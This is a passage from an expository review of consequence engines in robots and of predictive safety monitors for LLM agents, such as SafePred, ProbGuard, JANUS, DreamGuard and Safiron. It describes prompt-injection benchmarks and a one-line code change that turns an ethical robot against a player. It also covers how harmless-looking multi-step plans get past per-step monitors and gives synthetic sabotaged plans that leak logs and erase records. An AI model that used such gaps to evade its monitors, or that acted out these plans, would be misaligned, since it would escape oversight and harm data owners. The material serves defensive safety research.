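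Four experiments tested that order, with the tracks of five trials shown for each. A second robot again played the person. In the first experiment, the robot's default destination was dangerous and nobody else was at risk, so it went to the safe place instead. In the second, the person ordered it to the dangerous place, and it went. In the third, the person walked towards danger, and the robot stopped them, coming closer to the danger than they did. In the last, the person walked towards danger after ordering the robot to go elsewhere, and it stopped them before carrying out the order.

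The Nao version overrides the robot's current action only if the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevents pointless switching. In the two-person dilemma, this margin might have stopped the dithering. But two equally good rescues would have nearly equal scores, so the engine might have enforced neither and left the robot on its original course. Vanderelst and Winfield tested only one "person" at a time.

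### Proving that the engine follows its rule

Experiments cover only the runs that somebody carries out. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking instead. A model checker is a program that explores every possible execution of another program and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. To make this possible, they rewrote the consequence engine as two operational rules.

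The first rule, Model Applicable Actions, simulates every available action and attaches the predicted outcomes to it, such as "human, hole". The second, Evaluating Outcomes, filters the actions. It takes the types of party in order of priority, here humans and then robots, and for each type h keeps only the actions a with the lowest total severity:

S(a, h) = Σ severity(outcome of a for h)

In the four-move example, the filter for humans removes every move except "ahead right", so the filter for robots cannot narrow the choice further. If the person were safe in every case, all four moves would pass the first filter and the second would remove the two that endanger the robot. The controller then picks whichever remaining move takes the robot closest to its destination.

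In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh harm to a person unless the engineers set the weights to prevent it. Under the ordered filter, no lower-priority advantage can restore an action that a higher priority has removed. Severities still add up within a type, so with the scores from 2014, bumping into three people (12) would count as worse than letting one fall into the hole (10).

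Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine in a simulated world of 5 by 5 squares, with the hole in the middle and a robot and two people along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its destination, and that a person never fell into the hole if the robot believed that she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her.

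They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the second person did so with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its destination, and the hole was then often between it and the second person. The guarantee did not apply when the robot had no safe path to her. Because of the layout, the robot also never faced the dilemma of the physical experiment, since it could reach only the first person whenever both moved at once.

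A second check removed the grid. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot collides with something. In all 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. It selected an action that it predicted would put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would do the same or would make the human fall or collide with something.

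The proof shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, even if those predictions are wrong. The priorities may still be poor. For example, the robot must let itself be destroyed if that spares a person a light bump, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception. The language also cannot vary the severity of an outcome with the circumstances.

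Bremner and colleagues applied the logical approach to physical robots. Their controller compares options using rules in order of priority rather than an overall score, because arbitrary numbers are hard for people to interpret and can give a model checker too many cases to handle. If all the controller's proposals leave a person too close to danger, a separate planner generates possible ways to intercept the person. A recorder logs each decision for later inspection. The researchers verified the module that makes the decision, but they note that because the world is unpredictable, they can show only that the robot acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the right thing.

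### The same engine with one line changed

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor stood for the cups. One Nao played a person who had to guess the correct position, and the other knew which it was. The second robot could go to either position, point to either one, or do nothing, and it assumed that the person would go wherever it pointed.

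For each option, the robot calculated a value for the person, q_h, and one for itself, q_e. Both were close to 1 if the ending was far from the wrong position and close to 0 if it was at that position. One line of code determined which value the robot maximised.

| Value maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| q_h | Pointed out the correct position if she was heading for the wrong one |
| q_e | Went to the correct position itself and ignored her choice |
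| −q_h | Pointed to the wrong position if she was heading for the correct one |

The minus sign in the last row reverses the robot's preferences without changing its forecasts. If she is heading for the wrong position, doing nothing scores about −0.08 and correcting her scores about −1, so the robot lets her lose. The paper shows three replications for each version and each starting choice, which is enough to establish that the change works. The game provides little evidence of how easily someone could subvert a more complicated robot.

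Part of the danger comes from the engine's power to make the robot act. If the engine could only block actions, reversing the scores would make it approve harmful proposals and reject good ones, but the controller would still have to propose the harmful action. Formal verification also offers some protection, because the reversed evaluator would fail the check that Dennis and colleagues ran, provided someone repeated that check on the code installed in the robot.

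Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server before it can operate. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that prevention needs legislation. Winfield had thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he later wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he had serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

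### What the simulator has to know beforehand

All these robots worked in places that their designers had described to them. The e-puck received the position of the hole from software and the positions of the other robots from a camera system. Its world model was fixed in advance, so it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. An existing robot simulator provided the physics. Developers of software agents have no such ready-made simulator for a company's servers, and some use language models to predict outcomes instead.

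The models of people were simpler still. The e-puck's model predicted that a person would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and the robot updated this prediction every half second to correct errors. The Nao's model predicted that a person would walk straight to one of two places, stopping if the robot came within half a metre. These predictions worked well partly because the "people" were robots programmed to avoid collisions. A real person in a hurry might step round the robot and keep heading for the hole.

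The assumptions also fail when the other party is making its own predictions. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe two robots, each with a consequence engine, that had to pass each other. Four times out of five they passed without trouble. In the remaining cases both turned the same way at once and, like people in a corridor, briefly sidestepped back and forth before getting past.

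A longer forecast would require more computing time or fewer options. A ten-second forecast was enough for an e-puck, which could travel at most a metre in that time, but a car on a motorway covers about 300 metres. The engine also evaluates one action at a time, so, as Dennis and colleagues point out, it cannot detect when an action that looks harmless will leave the robot with only harmful choices later.

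Some harms do not show up in a simulation of movement. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to a person's free will, or to privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. In their example, a robot helps in the home of someone who smokes. The robot could predict the damage to the owner's health, but people are entitled to smoke in their own homes, so it would have to ask whether the owner understood the risk before deciding whether to intervene.

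## Predicting the consequences of a software agent's next action

SafePred predicts an action's consequences with a language model, whereas Winfield's robots used a physics simulator. Chen and colleagues built it because an action on a computer can look harmless, or even helpful, and still do damage much later. In their main example, an agent gets a Python project running by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. This breaks package managers and other services that depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

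A monitor that checks only the current screen and the proposed command would classify the command as a routine upgrade. Chen and colleagues call such monitors reactive. SafePred is predictive, meaning that it judges each action by its predicted consequences. It evaluates one action at a time, unlike classifiers that evaluate a whole plan before the agent starts.

### From safety documents to a risk score

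SafePred first turns safety documents into a set of policies. A language model extracts the constraints and prohibitions, merges those that overlap, and stores each with a number, scope, description and risk level. Chen and colleagues add a general policy, P000, which requires every action to be a meaningful step towards the user's goal. It is meant to catch actions that are safe in themselves but lead the agent away from its task.

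The world model then makes its two forecasts about the proposed action. The short-term forecast describes what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening. The long-term forecast covers whether the action advances or blocks the task, and whether the agent could undo it. The risk score r is a fixed function φ of V, the set of policies that the action would violate according to these forecasts:

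r = φ(V)

Chen and colleagues let an action pass if the score r is at most 0.7. In all their published examples, r is 0.8 if the action violates any policy and 0 if it violates none, so the score works as a yes-or-no verdict. An agent that keeps clicking the same useless button gets the same 0.8 as one that starts emailing details of its task to a stranger because of an instruction in a document.

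If no action passes, the guidance also suggests an alternative, and the agent revises both its overall plan and its next action. In one test, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights, and the world model predicted that the agent would type the made-up password "password" when the system asked for one. The agent followed the guidance to stop there and let the user type the real password. The agent gets a limited number of attempts, and the published algorithm does not specify what happens when they run out. A developer would have to add a rule, presumably that the agent stops.

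### One long forecast instead of many short ones

Errors accumulate when a model tries to foresee delayed harm in the obvious way, by predicting the next screen and then predicting each later screen from the previous prediction. If a model predicted each screen correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get ten screens in a row right only about 60% of the time. The real result is probably worse, because a wrong screen is a bad starting point for the next prediction.

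SafePred avoids this by having the language model predict the long-term outcome directly, without predicting the screens in between. People can often do the same. An experienced administrator knows that changing the system's Python version causes trouble without imagining each program failing. But the forecast then contains no intermediate steps to check. It also relies on the model's general knowledge of what tends to go wrong, so it will probably be least accurate on an unusual system.

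### What SafePred achieved on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. They used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm in which either an attacker has planted instructions for the agent or the agent may misbehave on its own. WASP tests agents against instructions planted on websites. The agent was GPT-4o, and the world model was Qwen3-Max, a large language model from Alibaba. "Compliance" is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the safety policies, as judged by a language model.

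| Monitor | OS-Harm: compliance | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: compliance | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Much of this improvement may come from the guidance. In a separate test, the monitors only had to label recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and another reactive monitor raised fewer false alarms than either. However, planted instructions cause harm immediately, so predicting later consequences is of little help on WASP.

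The better test of foresight is the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent complied in 41 of them without any monitor and in all 44 with SafePred. Without the long-term forecast, that number fell to about 41. With a general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed only one task.

SafePred's reported completion rate on these 44 tasks is 35%, but that figure repeats the result for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 matches it. The paper's other figures imply 11 out of 44, or 25%, one more task than the agent completed with no monitor. The gains were much clearer on the 56 short-term tasks, where compliance rose from 82.1% to 98.2% and completion doubled from 21.4% to 42.9%. The evidence for SafePred is therefore mostly about immediate harm, although it was designed for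 delayed harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

Chen and colleagues tried six language models as the world model on OS-Harm. Depending on the model, compliance ranged from 92% to 99% and completion from 19% to 38%. Weaker models often misclassified reasonable exploration as a serious risk, and with one of them the agent completed fewer tasks than with no monitor.

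One of the six was SafePred-8B, a small model that the researchers trained to imitate the forecasts of larger ones. It reached 94% compliance and 23% completion on OS-Harm, but its training samples came from the larger models' forecasts on the same benchmark. The researchers set aside 158 of the 1,575 samples for validation but do not report separating training tasks from test tasks. SafePred-8B may therefore have trained on the tasks it was tested on, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well it would comply on unfamiliar ones.

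SafePred also increased the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and nearly tripled the average latency. HarmonyGuard was just as slow but used far fewer tokens.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran SafePred on recorded runs from four benchmarks. It caught between 14.7% and 37.5% of the unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per call. The comparison disadvantages SafePred, because they were presenting a competing system and an agent in a recorded run cannot follow guidance. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also finds that relying more heavily on forecasts does not consistently improve safety.

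### Calculating the probability of harm from past runs

A monitor can also forecast from records of the agent's past actions, without a language model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, describes a household robot that turns on the stove and is then asked to fetch a parcel. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. They then count how often the robot moved from one state to another. Of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%.

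The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. To avoid treating a move as impossible just because nobody has seen it yet, Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every move that makes sense:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could sensibly follow i.

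Suppose engineers have recorded 83 runs of the office agent clearing disk space. The agent starts each run by searching for files to remove. It then either finishes safely or opens the log folder, where it either deletes the logs or goes back to searching.

| Move | Times recorded | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Searching → finished safely | 80 of 98 | 81/100 = 0.81 |
| Searching → log folder | 18 of 98 | 19/100 = 0.19 |
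| Log folder → searching | 15 of 18 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Log folder → logs deleted | 3 of 18 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

Let p be the probability that the agent eventually deletes the logs if it is now searching, and q the same probability if it is in the log folder. Then

p = 0.19q

q = 0.20 + 0.80p

Substituting the first equation into the second gives q = 0.20 + 0.152q, so q is about 0.24 and p is about 0.045. The probability of staying safe is 95.5% while the agent searches and 76% once it opens the log folder. If the engineers require at least 90%, the monitor lets the agent search and flags the run when the agent opens the folder, before it has deleted anything. If they require at least 96%, the monitor flags every run at the start.

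The calculation is based on what the agent has usually done from a given state, not on the command it is about to run. An agent in the log folder gets the same 24% whether it is about to list the files or delete them, unless the engineers define separate states for the two. In the recorded runs, the agent left the folder without deleting anything 15 times out of 18, so most flags raised there would interrupt harmless work. The counts also come from one version of the agent, so a new model with different habits would need new recordings.

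The method is attractive because it can come with a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is very likely to be within a chosen margin of the true one, provided that the states capture everything that matters. But the number of runs required can be impractically large. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario in their tests on a simulated self-driving car, which they acknowledge is well below what the guarantee requires.

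The monitor still gave useful warnings. In one collision scenario, it raised a flag 0.34 seconds before the crash when the required probability of staying safe was set at 30%, and 23.87 seconds before when it was set at 70%. With household agents, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% as many tasks as usual. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with the warning. The check took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for the car. Wang and colleagues did not test agents that operate a computer, for which a short list of yes-or-no facts is harder to write.

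### Training the forecast and the verdict together

SafePred relies on general-purpose language models, which were not trained to forecast with safety in mind. Their forecasts can be accurate but omit the detail that matters. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a graphics workflow on a computer and later plans to install a newer graphics driver for a different task. The new driver would break the earlier workflow. A correct forecast that the driver will install successfully would not reveal this problem, so the monitor has to connect the two tasks to object in time.

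Their solution is to train a single model on both jobs. It first reads the run so far and writes a summary of what is likely to follow, then uses the summary to judge whether the run is safe. In training, the reward for a forecast combines two measures:

R = (1 − λ)S + λU

S is the similarity between the forecast and what followed in the training example, U is how well the model judges safety using that forecast, and λ sets the balance between them. The training examples were 75,180 simulated partial runs. GPT-5.5 labelled each one "safe", "unsafe" or "potentially unsafe".

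Combining the two measures worked better than using either alone. With λ at 0.5, attacks succeeded or other unsafe outcomes occurred in an average of 7.2% of cases on three benchmarks, and the agent completed 68% of its harmless tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The corresponding figures were 14.5% and 35% with similarity alone (λ at 0), and 12.9% and 39% with the verdict alone (λ at 1).

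These experiments also provide some of the best evidence that the forecast itself is useful. When Xiong and colleagues had the trained model judge actions without first writing a forecast, the average rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. When they gave it a summary of what actually happened next, which no real monitor could have, the rate fell to 5.2%. The model's own forecasts therefore provided most of the benefit of perfect ones. The largest improvement over other monitors was on LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, where the rate was 84.2% with no monitor, 32.3% with the best alternative and 7.5% with the trained model.

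The model did less well when it could see only the first quarter of each run. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was then 28%, and on LPS-Bench it was about 50%. I would also be cautious about showing its forecasts to a person as an explanation. Half of the training reward depended on whether a forecast led to the right verdict, so the model may have learned to write forecasts that are more alarming, or more reassuring, than the facts justify.

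The same idea works on a phone, where one model can learn to describe the next screen and assess the risk of the tap that leads to it.

### Forecasts made of numbers

A monitor has to make a forecast before every action, and writing each one in words takes time. DreamGuard, a system by Lin and colleagues, instead uses a small neural network that summarises the run so far as a fixed-size list of numbers. Given a proposed action, the network predicts what the list will be afterwards and computes two scores from the prediction, one for immediate harm and one for harm that is building up. As an example of harm that builds up, the researchers describe an agent that leaks an internal file through steps that each look routine. It finds the file, moves it into a workspace folder and creates a public link to it.

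To teach the network to recognise such sequences, Lin and colleagues gave the steps before a harmful action a target score that rises as the harm approaches:

target = e^(−(d − 1)/ρ)

Here d is the number of steps left before the harmful action, and ρ controls how quickly the target score falls as d increases. The target is 1 for the step just before the harmful action, lower for earlier steps, and 0 for steps beyond a set distance.

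A call takes about 25 milliseconds on average. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly developing risks, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe ones. All the detection rates in that comparison are multiples of 1/27, so DreamGuard probably missed one unsafe run and raised one false alarm. Lin and colleagues had trained the network and set its thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 29.4% of safe ones, which would make it hard to use in an office.

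Predicting even one step ahead helped. When the network scored the present state instead of the predicted one, it wrongly flagged 25.4% of safe runs on another benchmark, up from 9.8%, and caught slightly fewer unsafe runs. But the agent can't learn from a list of numbers what it did wrong. DreamGuard can stop or pause an action, and the agent or a person then has to work out what to do instead.

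### The last moment when a safe ending is possible

Blocking an agent's action is not always safe. If a car is heading for an obstacle, a monitor that only refuses the next steering command will let it crash. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, uses a method from control engineering to predict whether the agent will still be able to avoid failure after an action. If it won't, the method replaces the action.

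The method needs a number ℓ that measures how far a state is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The safety value of a state s is the smallest margin the agent would ever have from then on if it did everything it could to stay safe:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

If V(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. These states make up the unsafe set, and an agent can be in one long before anything visibly goes wrong.

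One of the paper's examples shows this well. A shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. It can remove five items before checkout. If we measure the margin at checkout, the best it can do is keep the two cheapest items, for $31.46, so the safety value at the start is $18.54. An unguarded agent removed the $68.50 item, then the $23.95 item, then the $14.47 item. By that point it could do no better than keep the items at $16.99 and $34.00, which come to $50.99. The safety value had fallen to −$0.99, and the agent was certain to fail with two removals still to go. (It ended up spending $118.98.)

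The safety value is easy to calculate by hand with seven prices. For harder problems, Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error in a simulator to estimate it from a text description of the situation. In a driving task, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 44.4% for a version trained on a language model's assessments of single actions and 85.2% for a guardrail with access to the car's exact position. But the trained model overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56% of the actions that would lead to a failure it couldn't prevent. In the shopping test, which had only eight starting carts, the trained model and GPT-4o with no special training each succeeded on seven.

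A monitor that replaces an agent's actions can cause harm as well as prevent it. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a consequence engine against a player by changing one line of code. Such a monitor also needs a simulator that reliably predicts outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of software agent don't have one.

| System | What it predicts | What it does on a flag | Reported cost |
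|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred (Chen and colleagues) | Next screen and long-term outcome, in words | Explains the risk and asks for another action | 86% more tokens and nearly three times the latency |
| ProbGuard (Wang and colleagues) | Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | Warns or stops the agent | Up to about 100 milliseconds per check |
| JANUS (Xiong and colleagues) | Summary of the rest of the run, in words | Blocks the action | Two generated texts per step |
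| DreamGuard (Lin and colleagues) | Next state, as numbers | Holds or blocks the action | About 25 milliseconds per call |
| ReGuard (Pandya and colleagues) | Whether the agent can still avoid failure | Substitutes a safer action | Training in a simulator for each kind of task |

### From safety policies to a wider ethical standard

The tests of all these systems mostly cover attacks, accidents and broken safety rules. An ethical standard also covers fairness, honesty and the interests of people who aren't using the agent. For example, an agent that sorts job applications might discard everyone with a gap in their employment history. It would complete its task without deleting files or obeying an attacker, and the benchmark results don't show whether these monitors would flag what it did.

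SafePred is the easiest to adapt, because its standard is a text that an operator can replace without retraining. The new text would raise the interpretation problems that He and colleagues measured. SafePred also prompts the world model to predict an action's long-term consequences for the task, which doesn't include the rejected applicants. An operator would have to prompt the model to predict effects on other people too, and test whether those predictions are accurate.

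The policy P000 causes a more awkward problem because it measures every action against the user's goal. If the user asks the office agent to delete the audit logs, deleting them is a meaningful step towards that goal, and pausing to ask the administrator might count as a deviation. An ethical policy could forbid the deletion, but every option might then violate some policy, because the published scores give an unhelpful action the same 0.8 as a harmful one. The operator would need to rank the policies, much as GRACE ranks its reasons.

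The other systems are harder to change. JANUS and DreamGuard were trained on labelled examples of their standards, so a new standard requires new labels and new training. ProbGuard needs facts that a program can check in each state, such as whether the logs still exist, which rules out standards like whether applicants were treated fairly. ReGuard needs a measure of distance from failure, which is easy to define for money and obstacles but much harder for deception. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail works for one fixed specification and can't yet adapt to what different people need.

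These monitors also weren't built to detect harm caused by failing to act. They check whether each action is acceptable, whereas the consequence engine in Winfield's robots compared each action with the alternatives and could reject standing still. Suppose the office agent sees that the nightly backups have been failing for a week, says nothing and carries on clearing space. Each of its commands could pass, because no command causes the harm. SafePred can in principle consider several candidate actions at once, but Chen and colleagues tested it with one at a time, and it only separates acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones.

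An older method learned the standard from people's judgments of the forecasts. In 2020, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, which learns a world model from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imaginary sequences of events. People label these sequences as good or bad, and the labels train a reward function before the agent acts. The method searches for the most informative sequences to show people, such as those whose predicted reward is very high or uncertain. People can therefore correct a mistaken reward for a disaster that has never happened. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on simple tasks, including a navigation problem and a car-racing game, with programs instead of people providing the labels.

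For the office agent, this would mean showing auditors, administrators and other staff each plan's predicted consequences and asking them to judge it. They might well raise concerns that no safety document mentions. But they could react only to what the forecast showed. If it ended with a message that the disk had free space again, even an auditor might approve the plan.

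## Checking a whole plan before its first step

SafePred and similar monitors judge one action at a time, so they can miss harm that depends on several actions together. If the agent writes out its full plan before starting, a monitor can check the steps together. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this design plan-then-execute. A capable language model writes the plan, and a smaller model or an ordinary program carries it out. Developers can put a verifier between the planner and the executor, such as a person, another language model or a program that analyses the plan without running it.

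### Three acceptable steps that lose the records

Suppose the office agent's standard requires the audit records to survive, and a monitor enforces this by refusing any step that removes the last copy of a record. The archive folder is empty. On a Wednesday, the agent proposes this plan for freeing disk space:

| Step | Copies of the records afterwards | Step check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the archive folder to empty itself every Sunday | Originals | pass |
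| 2. Compress the logs into the archive folder | Originals and archived copy | pass |
| 3. Delete the original logs | Archived copy | pass |

On Sunday, days after the agent has finished, a scheduled job empties the folder and deletes the last copy of the records. None of the agent's own steps deletes it. Using the earlier values, the plan is worth 5 + 4 = 9 when the agent stops, the same as Plan B, but 5 − 5 = 0 by Monday, the same as Plan A.

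Leaving out any one step would have prevented the loss. Without step 1, the plan is Plan B. Without step 2, the monitor would refuse step 3, and without step 3, the originals would survive. The monitor therefore has to check the steps together. It also has to check what happens after the last step, because a simulation that ends when the agent stops would report a value of 9. The do-no-harm test that Lindner and colleagues formalised would flag the plan, but only if the engineers had included Sunday's emptying among the events that happen by themselves.

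### Running plans in a simulated kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen to find errors of this kind in plans written by language models. The kitchen's world model is symbolic, meaning it is made up of explicit facts and rules. Each of its 77 actions is defined by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. To grab an object, for example, the robot must have empty hands. Each of the 262 objects has fixed properties, changeable states and a location. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions from online cooking instructions, and the researchers corrected them.

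In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action meets its preconditions, but the simulator marks the board as contaminated when the raw chicken touches it, and the vegetables as contaminated when they touch the board. After the last step, it checks for contaminated food served uncooked and for other unresolved problems, such as an appliance left on.

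The same technique would work on the server. Step 1 would mark the archive folder as temporary, and step 2 would pass that mark on to the copy. After step 3, the monitor would find that the only copy of the records was temporary, without simulating the days until Sunday. However, someone would have to think of the rule that files inherit this mark from their folder.

Lu and colleagues distinguish immediate failures, which break a precondition and block the action, from latent failures, which let the plan continue but spoil the result later. Some latent failures are also irreversible. For example, a cook can add forgotten salt to a soup but cannot remove bacteria from a salad. The researchers gave six language models 100 cooking tasks each and ran the resulting plans through the simulator.

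| Model | Error-free plans | Plans with immediate failures | Plans with latent failures | Plans with irreversible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |

On average, only 7.2% of plans were error-free, but this figure overstates the danger. Most plans had immediate failures, most commonly because they ignored the robot's physical limits, for example by having it grab an egg while already holding a bowl. A real robot would detect that it couldn't do this and try something else. It would get no such signal from a latent failure, so the shares of plans with latent and irreversible failures are the better guide to danger. The models rank differently on those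 shares. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures, but fewer than half of those plans contained an irreversible one, compared with almost all of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the hazards themselves. They prompted each model to predict the effects of every action before committing to it, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans instead of 13, and the number with latent failures fell from 56 to 17. When the model instead drafted the full plan and then reviewed it against a checklist, 14 plans had latent failures. Reviewing the finished plan thus prevented latent failures about as well as checking each step while writing it, although the step-by-step method prevented more immediate failures.

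A further test measured prediction and judgement separately. When GPT-5.4 only tracked how objects changed, its average number of latent failures per plan barely changed, at 1.13 compared with 1.11. When it only checked for hazards, the average fell to 0.55. Better tracking did not help with hidden hazards until the model also had to look for them. The planner was checking its own work, so an operator could not rely on these checks if the agent's values were the problem.

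### Repairing the plan before it runs

*Guardian Angels in the Wild* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes a complete plan in a structured format and a simulator checks its safety and feasibility before the agent acts. If the plan is unsafe, the loop allows a limited number of repairs or escalates to a fail-safe. The accompanying benchmark has 200 scenarios in four domains: autonomous vehicles, automated insulin delivery, homes with several devices, and meeting management.

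The language models did well on the easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones involving several devices. Model judges agreed with people on easy tasks but consistently overrated plans for hard, safety-critical tasks. An operator who replaced the simulator with a model judge would therefore get the least reliable verdicts on these hard tasks, where checking matters most.

Nguyen's *VerAct* also found that language models verify their own actions poorly. Having them check constraints reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the timing of events or made arithmetic errors. With a separate symbolic verifier, agents succeeded in 80.1% of 28,080 episodes and never violated a constraint. That result covers only constraints already written in symbolic form, such as limits on medication or spending.

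Some errors in a plan are missing steps, which a program can find without simulating anything. *Soteria* (2026) requires the agent to write its plan as a graph of stages connected by tool calls, each with a condition that must hold before the call. In one example, a company's policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after verifying that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. Each tool call in the agent's plan is ordinary, but its graph has a path to cancellation that skips this check, so a verifier can reject the plan before the agent starts.

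### Training a guard on sabotaged plans

Most office work has no simulator like the one for the kitchen. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model called Safiron to read a plan and classify it. Training it required many harmful plans, which are rare and seldom public, so the researchers built AuraGen to generate them.

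AuraGen starts with a description of an environment, its tools and some constraints. A language model writes a plausible user request and a harmless plan for it. For the office server, that plan might be to list large files, compress the logs, check the copy and report to the user. Another model then adds a risk to the plan using one of four methods.

| Method | What changes | Example on the server |
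|---|---|---|
| Single step | One action | The agent compresses the logs into a public folder |
| Several steps | A run of consecutive actions | The agent sends the logs to an outside address and erases the record of the transfer |
| New branch | Everything after a certain point | After listing the files, the agent looks for passwords and emails them to a stranger |
| Bridged branch | The middle of the plan, but not the last action | The agent deletes the logs, then sends its usual report |

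A third model scores each altered plan on criteria such as whether the later steps still make sense after the change, so the researchers can discard weak examples. They generated about 20,000 training examples and found that Safiron learned best with four harmful plans for every harmless one.

For each plan, Safiron outputs a verdict of "harmless" or "risky", one of eight risk categories and a short explanation. The categories include privacy violations, financial loss, unauthorised actions, and bias and discrimination, which many safety tests leave out. They also include lack of accountability and traceability, which would presumably cover deleting the audit logs. Safiron was first trained to imitate labelled examples, then trained further with a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer, 0.5 for recognising a risky plan but choosing the wrong category, and 0 otherwise. The explanation did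 not affect the reward.

Huang and colleagues tested the guard on 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans written by eight other language models. Three reviewers had to agree that each pair of plans was plausible and correctly labelled.

| Guard | Correct verdicts | Risky plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% |
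| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of plans of each type. Huang and colleagues call the share of risky plans flagged "harmful detection precision", but by their own definition it is recall. Safiron's precision in the usual sense, the share of its flags that were correct, is about 91%. GPT-5 caught slightly more of the risky plans, but only by flagging almost every plan. Safiron chose the right category for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught, so its flags are more reliable than the reasons it gives for them.

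### What the injected risks leave out

Language models used the same four methods to insert risks into Safiron's training plans and its test plans. Safiron may therefore have learned, in part, to recognise signs of tampering. That would give it an advantage over GPT-5 on this test, but would help little with the plan to archive the logs in a folder that empties itself, because the agent wrote that plan as a coherent whole.

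In one test by Huang and colleagues, two human experts injected the risks, though they did so by editing AuraGen's harmless plans. The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each of two systems of cooperating agents. Accuracy was above 90% when an additional model first converted the plans into Safiron's usual format, but lower than on the main benchmark.

AuraGen's quality scores also favour deliberate attacks. One criterion is whether the injected actions' benefits to an attacker outweigh the drawbacks. When a robot reuses a dirty cutting board, no attacker benefits, so an example like that could score badly and drop out of the training data. The most successful filter the researchers tried was trained on reviewers' decisions about which plans to keep for the benchmark. This may have made the training data more like the benchmark than like real accidents.

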